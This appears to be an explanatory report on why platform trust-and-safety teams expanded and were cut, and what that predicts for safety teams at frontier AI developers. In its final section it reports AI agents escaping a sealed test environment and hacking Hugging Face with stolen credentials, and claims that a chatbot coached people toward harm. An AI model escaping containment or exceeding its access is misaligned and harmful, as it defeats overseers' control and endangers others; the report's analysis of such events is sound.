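Slow enforcement weakens the law's effect on hiring, but larger fines alone wouldn't fix this. If each of the 300 jobs in Dublin cost TikTok €80,000 a year, cutting them would save €24 million annually, and a fine the size of X's would wipe out five years of savings. But the threat of such a fine would give TikTok a financial reason to keep the 300 people only if keeping them made the fine less likely. Most of the Commission's findings so far have concerned archives, data access and product design, which TikTok could address while employing fewer moderators.

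So far the DSA has protected procedures much better than staff. TikTok has to keep assessing risks, paying auditors, answering complaints and publishing its moderator counts, even as those counts fall. This probably protects some compliance jobs, because the company needs people to write the reports. The law gives little protection to specialists who know, for example, Dutch extremist slang, unless the Commission is willing to argue that losing them leaves a company without "adequate resources".

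## Which kinds of safety work survived, and did the law protect them?

Since 2022 Meta, YouTube and X have kept their rules against child abuse images, terrorism and copyright infringement, and dropped many of their rules on hate speech and misinformation. Meta and YouTube have also added protections for teenagers. The work that survived was usually backed by a law. But X failed to answer a regulator's questions about child abuse, and scam ads persisted at Meta even though fraud is illegal.

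The penalties in the table are maximums. Companies rarely break down their staff by type of harm, so the staff column has gaps.

| Harm | Main law | Penalty | Staff after 2022 | Rules and enforcement after 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child sexual abuse material | US duty to report it | $1 million for a repeated failure to report | X planned 100 new moderators | Rules stayed; detection at X slipped for a time |
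| Terrorism | EU orders to remove it within an hour | 4% of worldwide revenue | Unknown | Rules stayed; detection had gaps |
| Copyright | US Digital Millennium Copyright Act | $150,000 in damages per work | Unknown | Rules stayed; YouTube's automated claims grew |
| Fraud and scams | Digital Services Act (DSA); US law mainly punishes the scammer | 6% of worldwide revenue in the EU | Meta reportedly cut one team entirely | Scam ads persisted |
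| Intimate images | US Take It Down Act | $53,088 per violation | Unknown | New duty to remove them within 48 hours |
| Youth wellbeing | State consumer protection and nuisance laws; UK Online Safety Act | $5,000 per violation in New Mexico; 10% of worldwide revenue in the UK | Meta cut at least 16 well-being staff in 2022–23 | Much stricter |
| Hate speech | Mostly none in the US; DSA where the speech is illegal | 6% of worldwide revenue in the EU | Cuts at X and YouTube | Looser at X and Meta |
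| Election and health misinformation | Mostly none in the US; DSA duty to reduce risks | 6% of worldwide revenue in the EU | Cuts at X and YouTube | Many rules withdrawn |

Copyright enforcement has unusually strong legal backing because copyright owners can sue platforms, and Section 230 doesn't block those suits. A platform avoids damages if it removes infringing material promptly after a complaint and bans repeat offenders. YouTube goes further, using software to compare uploads with owners' files. The software made about 1.6 billion copyright claims in 2022 and more than 2.2 billion in 2024.

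The American law on child abuse material is narrower. A company that finds such material must report it to a national clearinghouse, but doesn't have to look for it. The reason is constitutional. If the government forced companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents, who would need a warrant. Riana Pfefferkorn argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn* (2025) that the FTC had created this problem by settling with a platform it accused of "doing little to block" the material, and that defendants could go free as a result.

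### The 17 withdrawn policies

Free Press (2023), an American media advocacy group, counted 17 policies against hate and disinformation that Meta, Twitter and YouTube removed between November 2022 and November 2023. According to Axios' *Big Tech rolls back misinformation measures ahead of 2024* (2023), Twitter restored the accounts of prominent election deniers in January 2023 and withdrew its rules against misgendering people in April. That June, YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election.

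The 17 policies differ in kind. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* lists some of them. Twitter stopped letting American users report election disinformation, which clearly weakened enforcement. It also began accepting political ads, a business decision that some would defend on free speech grounds. Meta let users adjust how much they saw of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. PolitiFact reviewed the companies' election rules in 2023 and found that most hadn't changed since the 2022 midterms, though enforcement was inconsistent.

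Free Press also reported that the three companies had laid off more than 40,000 people, "with many of those job losses occurring on trust and safety teams". But that figure is roughly the total for all departments at Meta, Twitter and YouTube's parent, Alphabet, and the known safety cuts are a small part of it.

Free Press was studying threats to elections and had no reason to count copyright rules, so its count can't show that misinformation rules fared worse than copyright rules. Better evidence comes from January 2025, when Meta kept scanning for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud but scaled back its scanning for other violations.

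None of the three companies appears to have changed course since. In October 2024 Free Press found that neither they nor TikTok had committed to moderating claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Their positions now are roughly these:

- Meta has gone further, by ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening its hate speech rules.
- YouTube dropped its separate Covid rules in December 2024 and has offered some banned creators a way back.
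- X still accepts political ads. In early 2024 it restored a version of its misgendering rule, but soon limited it to places where local law requires it. Musk blamed a court ruling in Brazil.

Free Press' *Big Tech Backslide* (2023) reported that TikTok had withdrawn no policies by late 2023, but called its enforcement lackluster. TikTok has since cut many of the people who enforce its policies.

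### X and the Australian regulator

In February 2023 Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent Twitter a legal notice asking what it was doing about child sexual exploitation. The company left some answers blank, including the one on how quickly it responded to reports of abuse. eSafety fined it A$610,500 that October.

X refused to pay, arguing that the notice had gone to Twitter, Inc., which had ceased to exist when it merged into X Corp. in March 2023. eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice* reports that X lost in court in October 2024 and again in July 2025. In 2026 it agreed to a penalty of A$650,000. The judge wanted the amount to be a real deterrent and "not simply a cost of doing business". But even if X's ad revenue was half of Twitter's in 2021, X would earn that much from ads in about two hours.

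X broke a duty to report on its work to protect children, but the evidence on whether that work declined is mixed. X told eSafety that in the three months after Musk's takeover, the share of child abuse material it detected before anyone complained fell from 90 to 75 percent, though it said the rate later improved. It suspended 12.4 million accounts for child exploitation in 2023, up from 2.3 million the year before, which could reflect better detection or more abusers. In 2025 Thorn, a nonprofit that supplied X with detection software, ended its contract with X over unpaid bills.

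The regulator also found gaps at companies that did answer. In March 2024 eSafety sent six companies notices with questions about terrorism. Five years after the Christchurch livestream, Meta's Messenger and WhatsApp had no system for detecting livestreamed terrorism. YouTube's matching software caught only exact copies of known terrorist videos, although more than 800 versions of the Christchurch video had circulated within days. X challenged its notice again, so the report contains no answers from X. These findings cover one period, so they don't show whether counter-terrorism work got better or worse after 2022.

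### Scam ads at Meta

Fraud laws mostly punish the fraudster, and the platform can keep what the fraudster paid for ads. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher prices, which were supposed to discourage them but also earned Meta more from each ad.

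According to the documents, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Reuters also reported that in 2023 Meta laid off everyone on a team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Meta called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

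If the documents are right, obeying the law would have cost Meta more than breaking it. The DSA could change that, since the Commission's preliminary finding on scam ads could lead to a much larger fine. In the United States, the FTC asked for comments in September 2026 on whether its rule against impersonation should cover how platforms optimize ads, Newsroom America reported.

### Why youth safety grew

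Lawyers found a way around Section 230 by suing over the design of the apps instead of the posts on them. In the first case to reach a jury, a 20-year-old Californian named Kaley said features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that the judge told jurors to ignore what she had seen on the apps. She had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm.

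On 25 March 2026 the jury in Los Angeles awarded her $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70 percent, according to KIOS's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July. The sum is trivial for Meta, but thousands of similar cases are pending. In another test case, four companies settled with a Kentucky school district for about $27 million, according to AFP's *Social Media Giants Paid $27m In US School Lawsuit Settlement* (2026). More than 1,200 other districts have sued.

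A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before Kaley's verdict. It found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety, and imposed the maximum $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations (ConsumerAffairs, *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*). In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for creating a public nuisance, a legal claim that governments have traditionally used against problems such as polluted waterways. He also ordered five years of safety measures, including tighter controls on adults contacting minors and better review of child abuse reports (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Meta said it would appeal.

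The largest settlement came on 26 August, two weeks into the trial of a suit brought by four states. Reported totals vary. *Elder Fraud Risk And Pleading Lessons From Meta Cases* (Gilfix and Gicqueau, 2026) gives a maximum of $16.68 billion for the youth claims of 29 states. Adding the Cambridge Analytica claims brings that to $17.1 billion. The widely reported $18 billion probably also covers states that had sued separately, such as Tennessee. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the deal was too lenient, according to Boston 25 News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*.

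Meta will pay over ten years, so even if the total is $18 billion, each year's payment would average less than 1 percent of its current annual revenue. But the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that Meta already recorded about $10 billion in legal expenses from the settlement in the third quarter, when its operating income fell 37 percent from a year earlier.

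A second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict. TikTok and YouTube settled with the two teenage plaintiffs weeks before it, Meta settled with the second plaintiff after jury selection had begun, and Snap settled last, on 2 November. The terms are secret. Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner, said in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) that she thought Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal. Snap may also have decided after Kaley's verdict that settling was cheaper.

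### Age limits and Britain's Online Safety Act

Other countries passed new laws, including Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. It lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, which for Meta would be about $20 billion. The act covers illegal material such as terrorism and child abuse. Since July 2025, it has also required services that children are likely to use to keep them away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and some services must check users' ages to do this. Ofcom's early fines were for companies much smaller than Meta, including a £20,000 fine for the message board 4chan.

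The original British bill would also have made the largest platforms address lawful material that could harm adults. The government dropped that part in November 2022 after critics called it a threat to free speech. British politicians therefore made a similar choice to the American companies, protecting children more and interfering less in what adults could say.

Australia went further. Since December 2025, large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. In the first weeks, platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure counts accounts rather than children who left, and a child can have several accounts or open a new one with a false age.

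### What the companies built for teenagers

In 2023 TikTok set a default limit of an hour a day for users under 18. Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in 2024, which are private by default and restrict who can message the user. In 2025 YouTube began using software to estimate the ages of American users, so it could apply its teenage settings to people who had lied about their age.

Under the August settlement, Meta must go further in participating states. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* lists a default limit of two hours a day across both apps, which only a parent can lift, and a block on access between midnight and 6 a.m. Teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed that isn't personalized. The two-hour limit is still generous, but an engineer at Meta would have struggled to get any such limit approved five years earlier.

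Safety settings can exist without protecting anyone. In 2025 Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineering director, worked with academics and campaign groups to test 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They rated 30 as ineffective or no longer available. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. The lawsuits may make this problem worse, because having safety features helps a company defend itself in court. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that both companies pointed to their safety features when defending themselves against Kaley.

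Most of these protections are software, such as default time limits. They need engineers and researchers but not thousands of reviewers, so growth in youth safety may not replace many of the jobs lost elsewhere.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress hasn't passed the Kids Online Safety Act, but it passed a narrower law on intimate images, which Trump signed in May 2025. Platforms must remove an intimate picture, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a report from the person shown that it appears without their consent. The law covers AI-generated fakes as well as real photos. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a reporting process.

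The same FTC chairman who restricted how ad agencies could avoid political sites wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the TAKE IT DOWN Act deadline. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* reports that he also asked them to use hashes to stop removed pictures from reappearing. The FTC then warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, that they appeared to be breaking the law.

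It is too early to tell how well the Act works. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints in September, and there is no sign yet that the agency has taken a major platform to court. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* questioned the FTC's resources and priorities. The Act could also lead companies to remove lawful pictures that were falsely reported, because a company that risks a $53,088 penalty has more reason to delete a picture than to investigate the report.

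### Law, political agreement or automation?

Work against child abuse has a law behind it, support from both parties, and software that can match known images. Because it has all three, we can learn little from its survival about which mattered most. Cases where these factors conflict are more useful.

Automated safety work can survive without much legal backing. Facebook would probably remove spam whatever the local law, because software does it cheaply and users hate spam. But automation didn't protect work on hate speech, since Meta decided in January 2025 to make less use of software it was already running.

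Political agreement seems to protect rules better than enforcement. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Twitter wasn't liable for an Islamic State attack just because the group had used its service. American platforms kept banning terrorists anyway, and no prominent politician asked them to stop. No one campaigns to allow scams either, but Meta accepted large numbers of scam ads because removing them would have reduced its revenue.

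Fact-checking is the clearest test of whether the law protected safety work, since Meta stopped it in the United States and kept it in the EU. The company and its software were the same in both places, but the EU had the DSA. The test is imperfect because the EU also had politicians who wanted fact-checking to continue. Digitalt Ansvar found a sharp fall in Instagram moderation in the EU, which suggests that the law protected fact-checking better than it protected moderation in general.

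Meta made its largest changes to youth safety once refusing could cost it money. Both parties were already angry about Instagram at Frances Haugen's hearing in 2021, but Meta still cut well-being staff in its next two rounds of layoffs. Dozens of states sued in October 2023, and Meta introduced Teen Accounts 11 months later. After Meta had lost two jury trials and the states had argued that it could owe hundreds of billions of dollars, it agreed to time limits that only a parent can lift. Political anger did help produce the lawsuits, since attorneys general are politicians too.

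## Did outside pressure cause the rise and the cuts?

Outside pressure explains the hiring of 2017 and 2018 well, and Meta's rule changes of January 2025 nearly as well. It is a poor explanation for the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 and for TikTok's cuts in 2026. The main rival explanations are company finances, a change of owner, automation, and imitation of competitors. We can compare them by asking when each would lead a company to cut jobs, and which jobs it would cut.

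### What each explanation predicts

Blackwell quotes earlier research which found that trust-and-safety teams are "most often born in a crisis". If outside pressure drives hiring, we would expect companies to hire soon after a scandal, and mostly for the problem their critics are complaining about.

It is harder to test whether outside pressure caused the cuts than whether it caused the rise, because companies might make cuts either when critics lose interest or when new critics want less moderation. Any cut can be explained by choosing one of these afterwards, so a fair test requires identifying who applied the pressure, what they wanted and whether the company did it.

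| Explanation | When cuts should come | What should go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside pressure | When critics lose interest, or new ones want less moderation | Work that nobody outside defends, or that the new critics attack |
| Finances and interest rates | When revenue slows or investors demand savings | Jobs across the company, especially those that bring in no revenue |
| Change of owner | Within months of the sale, at that company only | Work the new owner dislikes |
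| Automation | Once software can do the work | Routine reviewing, while engineers stay |
| Imitation | Soon after a competitor's cuts, especially if they cost it little | Whatever the competitor cut |

Interest rates matter here mostly through their effect on share prices. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by mid-2023. Meta and Alphabet had plenty of cash and didn't depend on loans. But investors who can earn 5 percent on government bonds will pay less for profits a company might make in ten years, so they press managers to save money now.

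Commentators disagree about how much money mattered. Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, says the layoffs came as technology companies were "crashing off a post-pandemic stock market sugar high". Two months later, in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (2025), he doubted that their finances had ever been so dire, given what they were spending on AI. That spending shows that they could have afforded the staff, but it doesn't rule out a financial motive, because a company can cut one budget to pay for another. Meta's specialist teams stayed closed even after revenue recovered in 2023, so finances explain the timing of the layoffs better than their permanence.

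In *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026), the legal scholars Citron and Waldman argue that the field is turning into compliance work rather than collapsing. They say paperwork is replacing companies' efforts to make their services safer. This fits the EU, where TikTok kept producing its required reports while it cut moderators. It fits the United States less well, because no American law required Meta to replace its fact-checkers with paperwork. Jackson objects that social pressure and the threat of regulation, rather than regulation itself, supported many of the field's most important achievements. If he's right, a company may do more for safety while a law is pending than after it passes.

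### Does bad press change the rules?

The best statistical evidence on outside pressure comes from *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance*, a study led by Nahema Marchal and published in the journal Political Communication in 2024. The study aimed to find out how far Facebook, Twitter and YouTube change their policies in response to bad press, according to *New Article* (2024), an announcement from ZeMKI, a co-author's research center at the University of Bremen.

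Marchal and her colleagues analyzed 19,560 articles about the three platforms, which 26 American and British news outlets published between 2005 and the start of 2021. They trained software to recognize articles that criticized a company. About a third of the articles did, and most of those criticized Facebook. Criticism increased noticeably after the Cambridge Analytica story in 2018.

The researchers also compared archived versions of the companies' terms of service and privacy policies and, for Facebook and Twitter, community guidelines. Leaving out cosmetic edits, they found 252 policy changes, with 126 at Facebook, 90 at Twitter and 36 at YouTube.

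They then used a recurrent-event survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients go before each relapse. Here the event is a policy change. In the model, bad press accumulates article by article until the company changes a policy, and then the count goes back to zero.

The results are hazard ratios. The hazard is roughly the chance that a company changes its policies in a given week. A hazard ratio of 1.06 for negative coverage means that each additional unit of negative coverage was associated with a 6 percent higher chance of a policy change. If the chance was 10 percent, one more unit would correspond to a chance of 10.6 percent. The ratios multiply, so ten more units would correspond to about 18 percent. A ratio below 1 means that a change becomes less likely.

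| Since the company's last policy change | Hazard ratio | Chance of a new change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each unit of negative coverage | 1.06 | 6% higher |
| Each unit of total coverage | 0.98 | 2% lower |
| Each unit of non-negative coverage | 0.97 | 3% lower |
| Each unit of news about regulatory action | 0.87 | 13% lower |
| A policy change by a competitor | 0.68 | 32% lower |

The result for regulatory news is surprising. Companies may wait to rewrite their policies until they know what a new law will require, or they may respond to politicians in other ways, such as the hiring Facebook promised in 2017. The study doesn't test either explanation.

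The result for competitors is only weak evidence against imitation, because it covers policy changes on any subject and so can't show whether a company copied a particular rule.

The link with negative coverage was strongest in the first three months after a company's last policy change and had gone by about 32 weeks. Facebook changed a policy about every six weeks on average, so the later period matters mainly for its longer gaps between changes. The effect of bad press did not differ significantly when a company was earning more, which gives no support to the idea that only struggling companies listen to their critics.

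The study has serious limits as evidence about the history of safety teams. It measures policies, and a company can rewrite a policy without hiring anyone. It counts a looser rule the same as a stricter one, so it can't be used to determine whether bad press led to more moderation or less. It also ends in early 2021, before nearly all the cuts.

The study also cannot prove that the coverage caused the changes, as the researchers acknowledge. A livestreamed killing produces bad headlines, but it might persuade a company to change its rules even without them. The researchers did rule out the possibility that policy changes were causing the bad press, by checking the four weeks after each change. Their study is good evidence that platforms that get more criticism tend to revise their policies sooner, but it doesn't show whether criticism affects how many people they employ.

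### Public shocks and temporary exceptions

A company's concession to its critics may not last. In *Public Platforms* (2016), Ananny and Gillespie described a recurring cycle that starts with a "public shock", an incident that draws wide attention to how a platform works. People protest, the company makes an exception to its usual practice, and attention moves elsewhere.

Their main example is Uber. After Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's subway in October 2012, Uber's pricing software reportedly more than doubled many fares. Customers accused the company of profiting from a disaster. Within days Uber stopped the increases, paid its drivers double and gave up its own commission, which reportedly cost it $100,000. New York's attorney general later negotiated a cap on emergency prices, and Uber applied it across the United States but not abroad. When a gunman took hostages in Sydney in December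 2014, fares for people leaving the area rose to as much as four times the normal price. Uber apologized and offered refunds.

Uber made an exception both times but kept its surge pricing. Ananny and Gillespie argue that such exceptions apply only in narrow circumstances, largely on the company's own terms, and "can be quietly undone". Critics who objected to surge pricing in emergencies may even have implied that it was fine the rest of the time. An outcry could also act as a "release valve", using up anger that might otherwise have led to a lasting law. Marchal's model similarly resets the count of bad press after each policy change, but this is an assumption of the model, not a finding.

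After the 2020 election, Facebook rolled back many of its emergency election measures, which fits this account closely. But it kept adding safety staff for almost four years after the Russian ads scandal, which doesn't fit. Meta's changes of January 2025 don't fit either, because Zuckerberg announced them publicly, to an audience that included the incoming president. The theory explains how protections lapse once people stop paying attention, but not why a company would drop them because someone powerful is watching.

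### Six episodes compared

The ratings below are judgments. "Strong" means both the timing and the kind of work affected fit the explanation. "Partial" means only one fits, or the evidence is mixed. Investor pressure is included under finances.

| Episode | Outside pressure | Finances | Change of owner | Automation | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 hiring | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial |
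| Twitter, 2022 | Weak | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Meta, 2023 | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| Meta, January 2025 | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| Child-safety work | Strong | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| TikTok, 2026 | Weak | Unclear | Weak | Partial | Partial |

**2018 hiring.** Facebook and YouTube set their hiring targets within weeks of specific scandals, and governments kept up the pressure afterwards. Gorwa (2021), in *Platform Governance*, calls Germany's NetzDG the world's first law specifically on how platforms moderate, and lists France, Singapore, Australia and Brazil among the countries that followed with similar initiatives. Fast growth also helped by making it easy for Facebook to pay for more staff. YouTube announced its target a month after Facebook, but it had its own scandal, so we can't tell whether it was copying Facebook.

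Musk's arrival is by far the best explanation for Twitter's cuts in 2022, since advertisers were pressing for more moderation while he cut it. But Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs raise new alarms about how platforms protect users* reports that he also laid off people in security and site reliability, who had nothing to do with censorship. He presumably cut those jobs to save money. Twitter cut 80 percent of its safety engineers and 12 percent of its contract moderators, the reverse of what we would expect if automation were replacing reviewers.

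**Meta, 2023.** Meta cut jobs in every part of the company after revenue fell, so finances are the natural explanation for the layoffs as a whole, but they explain less well which safety projects it chose to cancel. AllSides' *Tech layoffs ravage the teams that fight online misinformation and hate speech* (2023), an excerpt from CNBC's report, says Meta "needed all the reputational help it could get" when its engineers finished the fact-checking tool that it later dropped. Demand for moderation hadn't gone away, but Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) says political pressure to leave up misinformation about Covid and vaccines was also growing in 2023, which would have made a new fact-checking tool less attractive.

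Jackson says Musk "kicked off the trend" and other companies followed. But Meta announced its first mass layoffs, of 11,000 people, only five days after Twitter's, which was too soon to have planned them in response. Imitation is more plausible for the second round, in March 2023, although Twitter's ad revenue was falling by then, so its experience gave other companies as much reason to avoid such cuts as to copy them.

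Meta ended its fact-checking program in January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg, and his party had attacked fact-checking for years. A shortage of money doesn't explain the decision, because Meta was highly profitable, and neither does automation, because Meta chose to use its detection software less.

Imitation explains part of the change, since Meta replaced its fact-checkers with Community Notes, an idea it took from X. But it doesn't explain why Meta wanted to replace them. Meta had earlier dropped its ban on ads claiming that the 2020 election was stolen, while X and Google loosened their own election rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Platforms Skirted the Spotlight and Stumbled in the 2024 Election*. The three companies may have copied one another, or they may have responded separately to the same politicians.

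Companies could also have learned from one another that loosening the rules had few consequences for them. Jackson notes that Meta's stock reached a record high after its announcement, though investors may have been thinking more about AI. He also quotes a safety worker, one of 20 people interviewed by University of Washington researchers, who thought that companies were trying to "test the boundaries of how little moderation they can do". On this view, companies imitate one another's cuts because each cut that goes unpunished shows them that outside pressure is weaker than they had feared.

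Child-safety work is the most useful comparison, because protections for teenagers grew at the same companies, in the same years, as other safety work shrank. At Meta, both kinds of work had the same owner, the same finances and much the same software, but the outside pressure differed. Parents, school districts and states were suing over harm to children, while no one was winning large verdicts over election rumors. Anchor Change's *The State of Online Safety in Social Media* (2025) reports a sharp increase in regulatory scrutiny in 2025, including new British duties on children's safety.

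The pressure led more clearly to new settings for teenagers than to jobs or influence for safety staff. *New 5Rights report exposes how tech companies silence Trust & Safety teams*, from the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, draws on testimony from current and former staff and reports that they lack real authority. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but the staff's complaint resembles Béjar's testimony to the jury in Oakland.

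TikTok cut moderators in 2026 while pressure on it was increasing. Moise (2026), in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*, reports that Britain's prime minister had recently said under-16s might face restrictions on social media from spring 2027. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is private, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it needed the savings.

The timing fits automation better. In October 2024, TikTok told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that software removed 80 percent of the material that broke its rules (*TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, 2024). By early 2026 the figure was about 97 percent, Moise reports. If TikTok counted the same way both times, the share of removals made by people fell from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

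The choice of jobs fits less well. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) reports that TikTok planned to outsource part of the Berlin team's work to contract workers. TikTok also planned to move some quality assurance out of Dublin. A company that was only replacing people with software would still need people to check the software, but it might prefer to hire them somewhere with lower pay.

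Meta had cut about 20 percent of its Irish staff earlier that year, according to Mint's *TikTok plans to cut nearly 300 more jobs at its European hub* (2026), which may have made it easier for TikTok to do the same. Local pressure seems to have made little difference. The Express Tribune's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025) says the restructuring behind the London cuts also affected moderators in Malaysia, where European law doesn't apply. TikTok had expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024, TBIJ reports. A comparable figure for 2026 would help show whether TikTok moved that money from moderators to software or spent less on safety.

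## What does this history predict for safety teams at frontier AI developers?

The social media record suggests that AI developers will add safety work after accidents and later cut the parts that no law requires. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic and ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models. Their safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, study why models misbehave, and build systems to monitor them.

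The five predictions in the table are inferences from a different industry. Events up to early December 2026 can test them only in part.

| Prediction | Why it might happen | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety staff grow after a scandal | Hiring is a visible answer to angry politicians, and few people object to it | Most serious incidents lead to no increase in safety staff within a year |
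| Work without legal backing goes first | A company pays no penalty for cutting it | A developer that needs to save money cuts required work as deeply as voluntary work |
| Required procedures outlast the people behind them | Laws and settlements specify reviews and reports but rarely staff numbers | Teams with required duties keep their size through several rounds of layoffs |
| Political pressure reverses | New officials may see the old safety demands as censorship or a brake on industry | Both parties keep asking for the same safety work after power changes hands |
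| Automation becomes the reason for the next cut | Managers can argue that a smaller team now does the same work | Developers automate most safety testing and keep the teams that did it |

### The response to the Hugging Face attack

The hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is the closest equivalent AI developers have had to Facebook's Russian ads scandal. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked the company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw.

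Unlike Facebook in 2017, OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a hiring target. But *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that in August it paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. In that sense OpenAI's response was stronger, since Facebook never switched off the News Feed while it dealt with a scandal. However, the pause ended on 28 August, while Facebook kept adding staff for almost four years.

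OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The same day, California sued OpenAI over the attack, but the suit can't have prompted the agreements, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November.

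ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, because the company linked the assessments to an accord it had signed at the White House. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything. No law seems to have required the assessments, but OpenAI had publicly promised them twice, and breaking those promises four months after the attack would have looked bad.

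The assessments are small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the evaluators' staff and choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. But thezvi, who praises the choice of evaluators, also thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

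Apollo did get some useful rights. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. If an employee tells Apollo something it can't independently establish, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. Meta's Oversight Board used a similar freedom in the Trump case.

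The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) includes OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded the team. It is undisputed that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. This is much like Facebook's break-up of Civic Integrity.

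The reorganization probably began before the scandal. On 11 July, ten days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety with research and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The attack therefore doesn't explain the changes, but it didn't stop them. So far it has led to a training pause and outside checks, with no clear sign of a surge in staff. The deadline for the prediction in this case is July 2027.

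### Which work went first?

OpenAI's Superalignment team is an early example of voluntary work that didn't last. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

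In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Voss attributes the decision to competitive pressure. The pledge was Anthropic's own policy, so the company could rewrite it without asking a regulator.

Both cases fit the prediction, but neither tests it strongly. Nearly all safety work at AI developers was voluntary in 2024, so almost any safety work OpenAI cut that year would have been voluntary. Facebook was a better test because it had both voluntary integrity work and privacy reviews that the FTC required.

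AI developers now have some legal duties as well. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. Neither law sets a minimum number of safety staff. The California law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes its reasons, so a developer can weaken a promise it finds too expensive.

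Youth safety may grow at AI developers for the same reason it grew at Meta. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed its case, according to the Associated Press. Those states say the chatbot hurts children and has coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a "Community safety report and new protections for teens", published on 30 October. If OpenAI later has to save money, this history predicts that these protections will survive, while research into risks that no state is suing over shrinks.

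### Procedures and people at OpenAI

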